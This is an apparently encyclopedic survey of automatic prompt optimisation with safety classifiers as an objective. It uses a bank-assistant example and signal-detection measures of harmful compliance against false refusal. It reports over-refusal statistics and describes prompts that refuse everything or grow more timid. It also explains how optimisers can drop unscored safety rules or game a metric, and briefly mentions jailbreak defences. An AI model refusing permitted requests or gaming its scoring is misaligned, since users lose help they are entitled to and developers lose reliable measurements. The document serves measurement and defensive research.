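# Safety-compliance classifiers as an objective in prompt tuning: task accuracy and guardrail adherence

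## What prompt tuning, guardrails and compliance classifiers are

Prompt tuning, or prompt optimisation, is an automatic search for wording that makes a language model do better at a task. It changes the text in front of each request and leaves the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, fixed. An optimiser program proposes new versions of that text, runs them on examples and keeps the ones that score best. A guardrail is a rule about what a deployed model may do, or a component that enforces such a rule. A compliance classifier is a model that labels whether a request or response violates a safety policy.

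Prompt tuning, guardrails and compliance classifiers come together when a developer tunes a system that must follow rules. Suppose a bank runs a support assistant. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, explains how to unblock a card and dispute a charge, and it forbids investment advice. To resolve more tickets without a human, the bank can give an optimiser the prompt, a few hundred old tickets and a way to judge whether a reply resolves a ticket. A reply that tells the customer which fund to buy may well count as a resolution. Unless the score includes the ban, nothing in the search discourages that reply, so some developers add a compliance classifier's verdict as a further objective.

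### The tuning loop

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem in a form that fits most optimisers. Write π for the prompt, x for an input such as a customer's message, and m for whatever the grader needs to know, such as the correct answer. A metric μ grades each output from 0 to 1. The optimiser looks for the prompt with the highest expected grade,

π* = arg max E[ μ(output on x under π, m) ],

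while making at most B graded runs, since every run costs time and money. Anything the developer cares about has to pass through μ.

To tune a prompt, the developer writes a start prompt and collects a search set, the examples that the optimiser may use. The model answers some of them with the start prompt, and the metric scores the answers. The optimiser, now usually a language model, then proposes a rewrite of the prompt. The model answers again with the rewrite, and the optimiser keeps it if the score went up. This repeats until the budget runs out.

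Most developers split the search set in two. They use failures from one part to guide rewrites of the prompt, and use the other part, the validation set, to choose which rewrites to keep. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends an 80/20 split above 200 examples and an even split below that. It also warns that without a separate validation set, the search tends to overfit, producing a prompt that fits quirks of the particular examples.

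The held-out set is a separate group of examples that the optimiser never uses. The developer runs the finished prompt on it to check the result. A prompt that wins many comparisons during the search wins partly by luck, and it can do worse than the original prompt on new examples. Agrawal and colleagues report such a case on IFBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model obeys output constraints, such as using a word at least three times. Its 294 test questions involve kinds of constraint that do not occur in the search set. One variant of the optimiser returned a prompt that did at least as well as the original on validation, which was guaranteed because the original was itself a candidate. On the test questions, the small open model Qwen3 8B scored 28.23 with the tuned prompt and 36.90 with the original.

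### How GEPA uses written criticism

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is the optimiser that much of the work from 2026 builds on or modifies. In each round, it picks a parent prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch of examples, three in the original experiments. A feedback function returns a score for each run and some text, such as a compiler's error message, a list of failed criteria or a human labeller's note. A second language model, the reflection model, receives the current prompt, the record of the runs and this feedback, and writes a new instruction. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and drops it if the average score does not improve. Otherwise, it scores the prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best validation average.

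The text feedback matters a good deal. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, a guide from a library for building programs out of language-model calls, a metric that returns only a number still works, but the reflection model then receives only the score, with no explanation of what went wrong. In the bank example, it would receive a zero without a note that the reply sent the customer to the wrong department.

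A tutorial from the same library, DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, shows how a rule in the metric can end up in the prompt. The task is to write haiku, and the metric penalises a poem, with written criticism, for repeating the season given in the input. Tuning turned a one-sentence prompt into a long list of requirements, including a ban on repeating the season or mood words verbatim. The small model's score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%, past the 82.4% of a larger untuned model, though the tutorial does not specify whether those figures come from held-out examples. A safety rule can reach the prompt in the same way if somebody puts it in the metric.

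*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) provides better evidence for the gains. It reports a GEPA run for a DeepSeek reasoning model on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, in which exact-match accuracy on held-out problems rose from 0.852 to 0.908 (p = 0.0047). A prompt improved by hand gained 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. The paper notes that this single tuning run does not establish how much another run would differ.

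Scoring each surviving prompt on the whole validation set takes most of GEPA's budget, and later variants try to reduce this. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) has the reflection model write five child prompts per round and fully evaluates at most one. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) uses 20 full validations where GEPA used 30. In seven of ten model-dataset pairs, one of its variants still scored highest.

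### What GEPA's Pareto front compares

A Pareto front is ordinarily the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. GEPA keeps a Pareto front, but not to weigh accuracy against something like safety, as a reader could easily assume from the name.

In the published algorithm, GEPA builds the front by comparing prompts across individual validation examples, all scored on the same metric, and recording which prompts hold the top score on each example. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), GEPA then prunes the redundant prompts and draws a parent from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which that prompt ties for best. The aim is variety, because a search that always refines the current best prompt tends to get stuck. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.44 points with the front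 and 6.05 when always refining the best prompt. In the MATH-500 run, GEPA discarded two proposals after testing each on a small batch. It kept a later prompt with a lower validation average on the front as a possible parent because that prompt did better on some problems.

PUPA is the closest thing to a safety objective in the original experiments. In this benchmark, a trusted model must get help from an untrusted one without leaking personal information, and the score combines response quality and leakage. GEPA raised the score from 78.57 to 94.47 with GPT-4.1 Mini, but the combined score does not show how much of the gain came from better privacy and how much from better answers.

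The GEPA library has since added other fronts. GEPA's *Candidate Selection Strategies* describes options that track the best prompts for each objective, or for each objective on each example, though the main function still defaults to the per-example front. The per-objective option differs from a textbook front because a prompt must be the single best on some objective to enter. In the guide's illustration, three candidates score 0.95 and 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, and 0.80 and 0.70 on accuracy and speed. The third never becomes a parent, although neither of the others beats it on both. If compliance replaced speed, this option would exclude the balanced prompt, which is very likely the one the bank wants. *MAGE* (2026) uses a textbook front, with accuracy, prompt length and a safety score as its objectives.

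### Other optimisers, and "soft" prompts

MIPROv2 is based on a method from *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024). In that method, a language model drafts instructions, the system collects worked examples from its own successful runs, and a statistical model predicts which combinations are worth trying. ProTeGi, from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter et al., 2023), has a model describe a prompt's flaws and edit the prompt to fix them, then keeps several of the best versions for the next round. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi et al., 2024) passes criticism of the final output back through each step of a system to produce advice on the prompt.

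All of these methods search over readable text, but "prompt tuning" first referred to a method that trains vectors. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a short sequence of trainable vectors ahead of the input and adjusted them by backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, while the model itself stayed frozen. Five such vectors contain 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion in a separate copy of the model. Researchers call the result a soft prompt. Lester and colleagues found theirs largely uninterpretable. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a bank that rents its model could not use it. Pryzant and colleagues point out that developers often have only an API.

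Soft methods are still used, and some of them serve safety. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a moderation classifier as its target, adjusting the vectors that represent a prompt until the classifier rates the output less harmful. The altered vectors still decode to the original words in every case, so a person inspecting the text would see no change. The bank's optimiser, by contrast, produces a document that a compliance officer can check for the ban on investment advice.

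### Forms of guardrail

The simplest guardrail is a sentence in the system prompt, which the bank already has. Tuning can remove it, because the optimiser rewrites the text that contains it. GEPA's reflection model writes a whole new instruction, and no step of the algorithm checks that the old rules are still there. GEPA's documentation advises developers to put ground rules in the starting prompt, and GEPA lets them constrain the rewriting, so the bank could require that the ban survive word for word. Even then, the model might not obey the ban once the prompt also contains two pages of new advice on closing tickets.

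A second form is a trained classifier. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on part of a collection of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model takes a written policy with numbered categories, the conversation, and an indication of whether to judge the user's messages or the assistant's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. The six built-in categories cover violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning, but not investment advice. The bank could write its own category into the input, and Inan and colleagues report success with new policies. The bank would still have to measure how well this works on its own tickets.

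*ShieldGemma* (2024), from Google, works in much the same way and returns a graded score. The model answers whether a text violates a stated policy, and the score compares the likelihoods of its two possible answers. With the settings that the team used for its evaluation,

p(violation) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

The developer then picks the threshold above which a text counts as a violation. The score depends on the policy behind it, and policies differ between guard models. For example, the rules behind *Libra* (2025), a guard model for Chinese text, include staying out of moral and ethical debates, which is not listed in Llama Guard's categories.

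The third form is an LLM judge, a general-purpose model with written grading criteria. It needs no training data and can be given any written policy. Its prompt can also be tuned. Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four tasks, one of which was tuning a prompt to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. Judges and classifiers differ little, since Llama Guard is also a language model with a policy in its input, so "compliance classifier" covers both here.

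### The classifier's two jobs

In deployment, a compliance classifier labels each of the assistant's replies before it reaches the customer, and the surrounding software withholds the ones that violate the policy. When the classifier is used as an objective in prompt tuning, the optimiser runs a candidate prompt on the search set, the classifier labels the replies, and the share without a violation becomes part of the candidate's score.

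A classifier needs different qualities for filtering replies than for scoring prompts. The ShieldGemma team says it released several sizes partly because small models suit online filtering, which has to be quick, while larger ones may do better as judges. If a filter wrongly passes a reply, one customer gets investment advice, but if the scoring classifier makes the same mistake throughout the search set, it can affect which prompt is chosen for every later conversation. A classifier that looks only for violations will give a perfect score to an assistant that refuses everything, so the score also has to account for refusals of requests that the rules allow.

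Tuning against a model's grades is already routine. *Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a study of how models handle questions with false premises, ran GEPA against a grade from 0 to 5, with Gemini 3 Flash both giving the grades and writing the new prompts. Adding a safety score takes only a few more lines of code. GEPA's documentation has a sample that records accuracy, efficiency and safety for every example, with accuracy as the primary score. Under the default per-example front, GEPA chooses both the parent prompts and the final prompt by the primary score alone, so the safety scores would be recorded without influencing the search. To make compliance count, the bank would have to either build the classifier's verdict into the primary score or switch to a front that includes objectives, which changes only which prompts become parents.

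## Guardrail adherence as two kinds of error

A bank that wants compliance to count in its prompt search has to decide which errors to measure, because its assistant can get the ban on investment advice wrong in two opposite ways. Telling a customer which fund to buy is harmful compliance, because the rules say to refuse that request. Turning away a customer who asks which of two savings accounts pays more interest is a false refusal, or over-refusal, because the bank allows that question. Guardrail adherence covers both errors, so an assistant adheres well only if it avoids both.

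Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, give each error its own rate:

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe reply | harmful request)

false refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

The vertical bar means "given", so each rate has its own denominator. Al Hasan and Biswas measured both rates on 21 open-weight models, using two of those models as judges. The correlation between the rates was −0.032, which is indistinguishable from zero. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that look harmful, along with harmful ones for comparison. On this benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the harmless requests and complied with 29.71% of the harmful ones. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.70% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. A model's readiness to refuse is therefore a very poor indicator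 of how safe it is compared with other models.

The false refusal rate also depends heavily on which allowed requests go into the test. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares defences against jailbreaks for a model that generates text by diffusion. With Self-Reminder, a safety prompt, the model refused on average less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, a set of safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, Self-Reminder raised the refusal rate by 8.34 percentage points from the undefended model's 12.22%. RPO, a defence whose wording comes from an automatic search, raised it by 16.11 points from the same baseline. If the bank tested only with customers who want to unblock a card, it would probably find no false refusals. The saver comparing interest rates belongs in the test because that question sounds a little like a request for advice.

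### Why one refusal rate is not enough

Suppose tuning raises the share of investment-advice requests that the assistant refuses from 74% to 82%. The new prompt may have made the model better at recognising such requests, or just more likely to refuse anything that mentions money. Only the refusal rate on allowed requests can distinguish these explanations. The same ambiguity applies to any improvement measured only on harmful requests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai app's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. That result alone could come from better recognition or from more caution. Anthropic tests benign requests separately.

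The extreme case is a prompt that refuses everything, which scores perfectly if only forbidden requests count. The usual remedy is a balanced score, which gives half its weight to refusing forbidden requests and half to serving allowed ones:

balanced score = ½ [H + (1 − FA)]

Here H, the hit rate, is the share of forbidden requests that the model refuses, and FA, the false-alarm rate, is the share of allowed requests that it refuses. A prompt that refuses everything has H = 1 and FA = 1, and one that refuses nothing has H = 0 and FA = 0, so both score 0.5. The prompt that refuses nothing would score 99% on plain accuracy if one ticket in a hundred asked for forbidden investment advice.

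However, if one request in a hundred is forbidden, a balanced score that weights its two halves equally treats one harmful compliance as being as bad as 99 false refusals, whether or not the developer notices. The bank might accept that weighting for investment advice but find it absurd for a rule about tone of voice.

Balanced accuracy can give nearly the same score to models that need opposite corrections. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a related decision, whether a model should call a software tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many that did not need it. The models were about equally good at telling when a call was needed, but differed in how readily they made one.

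### Discriminability and the refusal criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study observers who must report whether a signal is present, measures each of these qualities separately. It assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence that the rules forbid it, and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. In the standard version, the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for allowed requests and one for forbidden requests.

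Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The refusal criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the centres. A lower c means more refusals of both kinds of request. Both numbers come from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The equations z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c convert d′ and c back to the rates.

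If a model has d′ = 2.4 and its prompt puts c at 0.553, then z(H) is 1.2 − 0.553 = 0.647, so it refuses about 74% of forbidden requests. z(FA) is −1.2 − 0.553 = −1.753, so it refuses about 4% of allowed ones. If a new prompt lowers c to 0.302 and leaves d′ unchanged, refusals rise to about 82% of forbidden requests and 6.7% of allowed ones. The model is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart, so the bank gets more correct refusals only by accepting more false ones.

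| Prompt | Forbidden requests refused | Allowed requests refused | Balanced score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 2.58 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | −2.58 |
| Starting prompt | 74% | 4.0% | 0.85 | 2.40 | 0.553 |
| More timid prompt | 82% | 6.7% | 0.87 | 2.40 | 0.302 |
| Prompt that separates better | 82% | 4.0% | 0.89 | 2.65 | 0.43 |

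The timid prompt has a higher balanced score than the starting prompt, 0.87 to 0.85, only because its threshold is nearer the midpoint. For any fixed d′, the balanced score is highest at c = 0. A two-point gain in balanced score during optimisation may therefore come from a better prompt or only from a shifted threshold.

The values for the two extreme prompts need a small correction because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. Analysts commonly add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating the refusal rate. The table assumes 100 requests of each kind.

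All points with the same discriminability d′ lie on a single curve of H against FA, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The criterion determines the position on the curve, and d′ determines how close the curve comes to the ideal corner, where the model refuses every forbidden request and no allowed one.

A new model can be better at telling which requests to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, working as a coding agent, refused 84.3% of 61 harmful cyber requests, against 66.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It helped with 98.9% of 61 sensitive but permitted ones, up from 88.7%. If we count every permitted request a model didn't help with as a refusal, d′ rose from about 1.6 to about 3.3 and the criterion c from about 0.4 to 0.6, so Haiku 5.5 has, if anything, a slightly higher threshold for refusing. Some other upgrades mostly move the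 threshold. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, d′ went from 1.27 to 1.32 between two DeepSeek generations, while c went from 0.49 to 0.76, towards acting. GPT-5.5, however, improved on GPT-5.4 in d′, from 1.37 to 1.78.

### What system prompts change

It would be useful for the bank to know which of the two numbers a prompt can change. The most direct evidence comes from *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026). They wrote 72 system prompts, covering eight families at three levels of clarity, with three wordings for each combination. Each family had its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or answering only on sufficient evidence. Vague prompts only named the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), explicit prompts stated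 when it applies, and the third level added what to do in doubtful cases.

Gupta and Tanwisuth ran 13 models on the same requests under these prompts. The requests came from HarmBench, which contains harmful requests; XSTest, which contains safe requests and unsafe ones for contrast; and IHEval, which tests conflicts between instructions. They calculated d′ and c from HarmBench and XSTest only, using 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests for most models. A language model labelled each reply, and every label other than refusal counted as a non-refusal.

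They then measured how much of the variation in each number is associated with the model, the prompt family and the clarity level. They used partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains, excluding the variation explained by the other factors. These shares do not add up to 1.

| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
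| Clarity level | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The choice of model has the largest effect on both d′ and c. The factors a prompt writer controls mainly affect the criterion, c. Average c was lowest for Refuse prompts (0.302) and highest for Answer prompts (0.553), and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. Clearer prompts made models more willing to refuse, with c falling from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363 over the three levels of clarity, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

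Prompts did have some effect on discriminability. Answer prompts had an average d′ of 2.46, against 2.28 for Clarify prompts and 2.25 for Evidence prompts, and both differences are statistically significant. At a middling criterion, the gap between 2.46 and 2.25 corresponds to roughly three more refusals per hundred forbidden requests and one fewer per hundred allowed requests. This effect is smaller than that of the 0.25 gap in c, because a change of 0.21 in d′ moves each rate by only about 0.1 on the z scale, while a change of 0.25 in c moves each by the full 0.25.

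Most other comparisons of d′ between families were not significant, and their direction varied from model to model. If a family helps some models and hurts others, an average over 13 models will show little effect, even though the family could matter for the one model the bank is tuning for. Some of the variation is surely noise, however, and we can't tell how much from the published averages.

The exact figures are uncertain. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that saw the replies but not the requests. The three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests per prompt, so the estimate of 4.08 for Gemini's d′, the highest in the study, rests on very little data. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on the ten models with full coverage and again on 28 requests that all 13 models had answered. The absolute values of d′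 changed, but prompt family explained more of c than of d′ both times (0.360 against 0.063, and 0.215 against 0.060). The main contrast therefore looks robust to these changes in the data, but it concerns hand-written prompts with a single priority each, which are much simpler than the prompts that deployed assistants run on or that optimisers produce.

### Choosing a point and improving the curve

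For tuning, the likely consequence is that a search over prompts can often choose where on the model's curve the assistant operates but may not be able to improve the curve. Choosing the point is still worth doing. Under the bell-curve model, the cheapest threshold is

c = ln(β) / d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm and β is the frequency of allowed requests times the cost of a false refusal, divided by the frequency of forbidden requests times the cost of a harmful compliance. Suppose again that one ticket in a hundred asks for investment advice and that d′ is 2.4. If the bank thinks a harmful compliance 20 times as bad as a false refusal, the best c is about 0.67. The assistant then refuses 70% of forbidden requests and 3% of allowed ones. If the bank thinks it 500 times as bad, c should be about −0.67, and the assistant refuses 97% and 30%. No amount of rewording will get both good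 numbers at once if d′ is stuck at 2.4.

Methods that intervene more deeply than a prompt often show the same pattern. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on steering, which pushes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction. Stronger steering towards refusal raised both correct and false refusals, and the gap between them was widest at medium strength, as a moving threshold would produce. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), even training for safety and helpfulness simultaneously moved the model to another point on the same trade-off line between the two. Dong and colleagues could shift the criterion by steering, or by training a model on its own steered copy, without significantly changing sensitivity, their name for discriminability. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved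 the criterion.

Some evidence on the wording of safety instructions points the other way. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Gemma 3 1B with and without a one-sentence safety instruction. The instruction reduced compliance with harmful requests from 26.53% to 13.81% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 11.59% to 19.59%. In signal-detection terms, d′ rose from about 1.82 to 1.95 and c fell from 0.28 to −0.12, so the instruction mostly made the model more likely to refuse. Adding a hand-written suffix cut harmful compliance by a further 3.75 points and raised false refusals by another 5.96. d′ barely changed, at about 1.94, so the suffix almost entirely shifted the threshold.

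Dherin and colleagues then searched over the suffix. Their search measures how strongly the instruction changes the model's internal activations, whereas GEPA scores replies. It looks for text with a strong effect on harmful requests and a weak effect on harmless ones. RPO, the searched defence that added many false refusals on XSTest, has no penalty for affecting harmless requests. The search produced 65 versions of a readable suffix that beat the original instruction on both errors during selection, and 31 of them did so again on 100 held-out pairs of requests. The version they rank first reduced compliance with harmful requests by 2.96 points and refusals of harmless ones by 0.82 points, which puts d′ at about 2.12. A soft prompt, made of trained vectors, reached about 2.30.

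This improves the curve, so the claim that prompts only move the threshold is too strong. But the gains are modest, and the evidence for them is weak in places. For the top readable suffix, the 95% interval on the change in false refusals runs from −9.58 to +7.94 points. The intervals reflect only repeated runs on the same 100 pairs, so a fresh set of requests would add uncertainty. The "readable" text is partly ungrammatical. All the models are from the Gemma family, and the gains carried over unevenly to other benchmarks. The search also needs access to the model's activations, which a bank that rents its model does not have.

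Detecting a similar gain from an ordinary optimiser would also take many test requests. Suppose the bank tests a prompt on 100 forbidden and 100 allowed requests and sees refusal rates of 74% and 4%. The standard error of d′ is then about 0.27, larger than any gain from readable wording in the Gemma experiment. Reducing it to 0.1 would take around 700 requests of each kind. The standard error of c is half as large, so a search on a few hundred old tickets will detect threshold shifts much more reliably than improvements in discriminability.

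### Replies that neither refuse nor comply

Many replies are neither a refusal nor a direct answer, and Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted theirs into six kinds: compliance, refusal, clarification (asking for more information before acting), safe help (declining the unsafe part and offering a safe alternative), putting higher-priority instructions first, and treating quoted or retrieved text as data instead of obeying it. Clarification made up 47.4% of replies under Clarify prompts and 32.3% under the other prompt families. Safe Help prompts raised safe help from 2.77% to 6.75%.

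The d′ calculation above treats every category except refusal as a non-refusal. An assistant that declines to recommend a fund but offers to explain how the bank's advisers work therefore counts as having missed a forbidden request, just as if it had named a fund. This rule may explain some of the apparent disadvantage of Clarify prompts in d′. The judge also identified safe help poorly, agreeing with a human rater on only 5 of the 27 replies that the rater put in that category.

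A reply that does not refuse an unsafe request is not necessarily harmful. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses unsafe XSTest requests to test a model without chat training. The WildGuard classifier labelled refusal and harm separately, and it labelled only 62% of the replies that did not refuse as harmful. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would therefore have overstated harmful compliance by a wide margin. For the same reason, Al Hasan and Biswas count a safe reply to a harmful request as safe even when the model has not refused.

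The choice of label matters just as much for allowed requests. *OPIUM* (2026) divides replies to harmless but sensitive-looking requests into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. Plain steering towards refusal cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful compliance from 32.50% to 14.06%, but it also cut full answers to harmless requests from 56.29% to 38.36%. With OPIUM's own method, the model fully answered 61.32% of the harmless requests and partially answered another 33.02%. It therefore directly refused fewer than 6% of them but gave less than a full answer to nearly 39%, and either figure could be reported as the false refusal rate.

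Some developers now deliberately train models towards the middle ground. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its earlier model o3 to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. When asked for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 gave full details for one wording of the request and refused another. OpenAI trained GPT-5 by judging its replies instead. The model may answer directly, give a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, or refuse with a reason and an alternative. In OpenAI's comparisons, this training made models safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and more helpful overall. Later work such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to keep the refusal and add the explanation and the alternative.

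The bank's labels determine which prompts score well in the search. A prompt that makes the assistant answer every ticket with a clarifying question would never recommend a fund or refuse a customer. Its harmful compliance rate and false refusal rate would both be zero, but no customer would get a card unblocked. To rule that prompt out, the half of the score that covers allowed requests has to measure whether customers got what they asked for, not just whether they were refused.

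## What tuning for accuracy alone does to guardrail behaviour

If the bank tunes its assistant's prompt only to resolve tickets, the assistant could become either more or less likely to recommend a fund. The way optimisers work gives reasons to expect either change, but few researchers have measured refusals before and after a search that rewarded accuracy alone. In the closest experiment, a rule about when not to answer survived tuning almost intact. The large drops in refusals occurred in agents that built up notes from their own work, and in searches that also rewrote the code around the model.

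Papers on optimisers mostly report little beyond the target score. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) presents a method that can rewrite an agent's prompts, tools and control logic. The paper does warn that its experiments included no dedicated tests of misuse and that the method does not check whether the resulting behaviour meets safety or policy requirements.

### Rules that the score leaves out

If none of the bank's 300 search tickets contains a request for investment advice, a prompt with the ban and an otherwise identical one without it will get the same score, apart from chance. A rewrite can then drop or soften the ban without lowering the score. Only the reflection model's tendency to copy old text into the new prompt would preserve the ban.

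If some tickets do ask for advice, the search can weaken the ban, because every correct refusal counts as an unresolved ticket. With one such ticket in a hundred and batches of three, about 3% of GEPA's rounds (1 − 0.99³) include one. Over 100 rounds, the reflection model would get about three refusals marked as failures, and the obvious fix for each is to let the assistant answer. One accepted rewrite that does this may be enough to weaken the ban, since later prompts can be built from it.

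All of this is inferred from how the algorithm works. Losing a safety rule would probably matter, since Gemma 3 1B complied with about twice as many harmful requests without the instruction that Dherin and colleagues tested, but that result doesn't show whether optimisers actually lose such rules.

Han and Kim (2026) tested this question in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, then ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad with Claude Haiku 4.5 answering and Claude Sonnet 5.5 writing the prompts. On two question-answering tasks, the starting prompt contained rules that the score left out. The model had to reply with only a single JSON object (structured text that software can read), keep its answer to 20 words, and answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the supplied passages did not contain enough information. On one task,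 HotpotQA, it also had to cite passages from the input.

The abstention rule is the one most like a guardrail, since it tells the model to withhold an answer. The search set contained only answerable questions, so the search would not have penalized a prompt that never abstained.

On HotpotQA, tuning prompts for accuracy alone lowered measured guardrail adherence because it made many replies too long for the experiment's length limit. Exact-match accuracy rose from 19.3% to between 40.6% and 53.6%, depending on the optimiser, while the share of unanswerable questions on which the model was scored as correctly abstaining fell from 89.3% to 58.0% with TextGrad, 32.7% with GEPA and 22.2% with MIPROv2. The tuned prompts led the model to reason in writing before answering, and the experiment cut off every reply at 200 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Many replies ended before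 the answer began, and Han and Kim's scoring rule counted those as breaking every rule about content.

When Han and Kim reran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model abstained on 87.8% to 90.4% of the unanswerable questions, about as often as before tuning, and accuracy was even higher. The tuned prompts still contained each rule's key phrase in 61 of 63 cases, although a phrase search would miss a rule that the rewrite had weakened or contradicted elsewhere.

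The format rule fared worse. The model already broke it with the starting prompt, mostly by wrapping the JSON object in a code block. After tuning, the model opened 26% to 62% of its replies with reasoning, which the rule forbids, up from 2.7%. The rule was still in the prompt, but prompts that led the model to break it scored higher, probably because written reasoning helps with HotpotQA's multi-step questions. Han and Kim did not test that explanation separately.

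If none of the tickets used in the search contain requests for investment advice, the bank's ban on giving it is roughly like the abstention rule, and the result is reassuring. If some do, breaking the ban raises the score, as breaking the format rule probably did.

The experiment was also small. Each run made at most 500 calls to the task model and tried between one and ten distinct prompts, far fewer than a normal GEPA search. Han and Kim estimate that the design could miss net changes smaller than about 15 points. A longer search would give the reflection model many more chances to drop a rule.

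### Pressure to answer

Most accuracy metrics count a refusal as a wrong answer, so an instruction such as "always give an answer" can only help. There is fair evidence that human-written instructions of this kind reduce refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared prompts that forced an answer with looser ones, on tasks where any refusal was a mistake. With the looser prompts, several models refused often. When asked to judge whether a text was offensive, Llama 2 13B refused 74.29% of the time and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.65% of the time. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

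Those percentages come from old models and are probably out of date, but Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern in newer models, where their Answer prompts led to the fewest refusals. It is less clear how often an optimiser adds such an instruction on its own.

A fixed output format could have the same effect without mentioning refusals. Suppose the bank's ticket software marks a reply as resolved when it contains a product name and a next step, and tuning produces a prompt that demands exactly those two fields. The model then has no field for a refusal, so it has to either name a product or break the format. This is again an inference, and Han and Kim's result does not contradict it, because their format included an approved way to abstain. The bank could do the same by adding "cannot help with this" to the allowed values before tuning starts.

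### Changes that make a prompt stricter

Tuning for accuracy can also make an assistant refuse questions it is allowed to answer. If the grader penalises unsupported statements, the reflection model may well add "answer only from the help pages" to the prompt. The assistant would then turn away a customer who wants to compare two savings accounts, because the help pages do not compare them. A narrower scope, such as "you handle cards and disputes", could also make it refuse allowed questions on other topics.

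In preliminary experiments for *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), changing only the system prompt substantially raised or lowered the refusal rate. However, those prompts told the model whether to put helpfulness or safety first, and tuning for accuracy is unlikely to produce instructions that direct. Optimisers also tend to replace short prompts with long, explicit ones. This might make models more cautious by accident, since clearer prompts made models more likely to refuse in Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests.

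Han and Kim measured one shift towards caution after accuracy-only tuning. On SQuAD 2.0, where each question comes with a single passage, the tuned prompts reduced violations of the abstention rule by 2.0 to 5.7 points, counted over all test questions. Exact match on the answerable questions rose from 35% to at least 72%, so the model was not just abstaining more across the board. Tuning seems to have made the model better at distinguishing which questions it could answer, even though the score did not reward abstaining.

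Individual clauses can also affect one kind of error without affecting the other. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automatic loop in which GPT-5.3-Codex proposed changes to the controls around Claude Haiku 4.5, and each change was kept or rejected based on a test of both kinds of error. One accepted clause was an instruction not to refuse a request on general grounds of legality or terms of service if the request fell outside the listed harm categories. It cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% and left unsafe behaviour at 1.1%.

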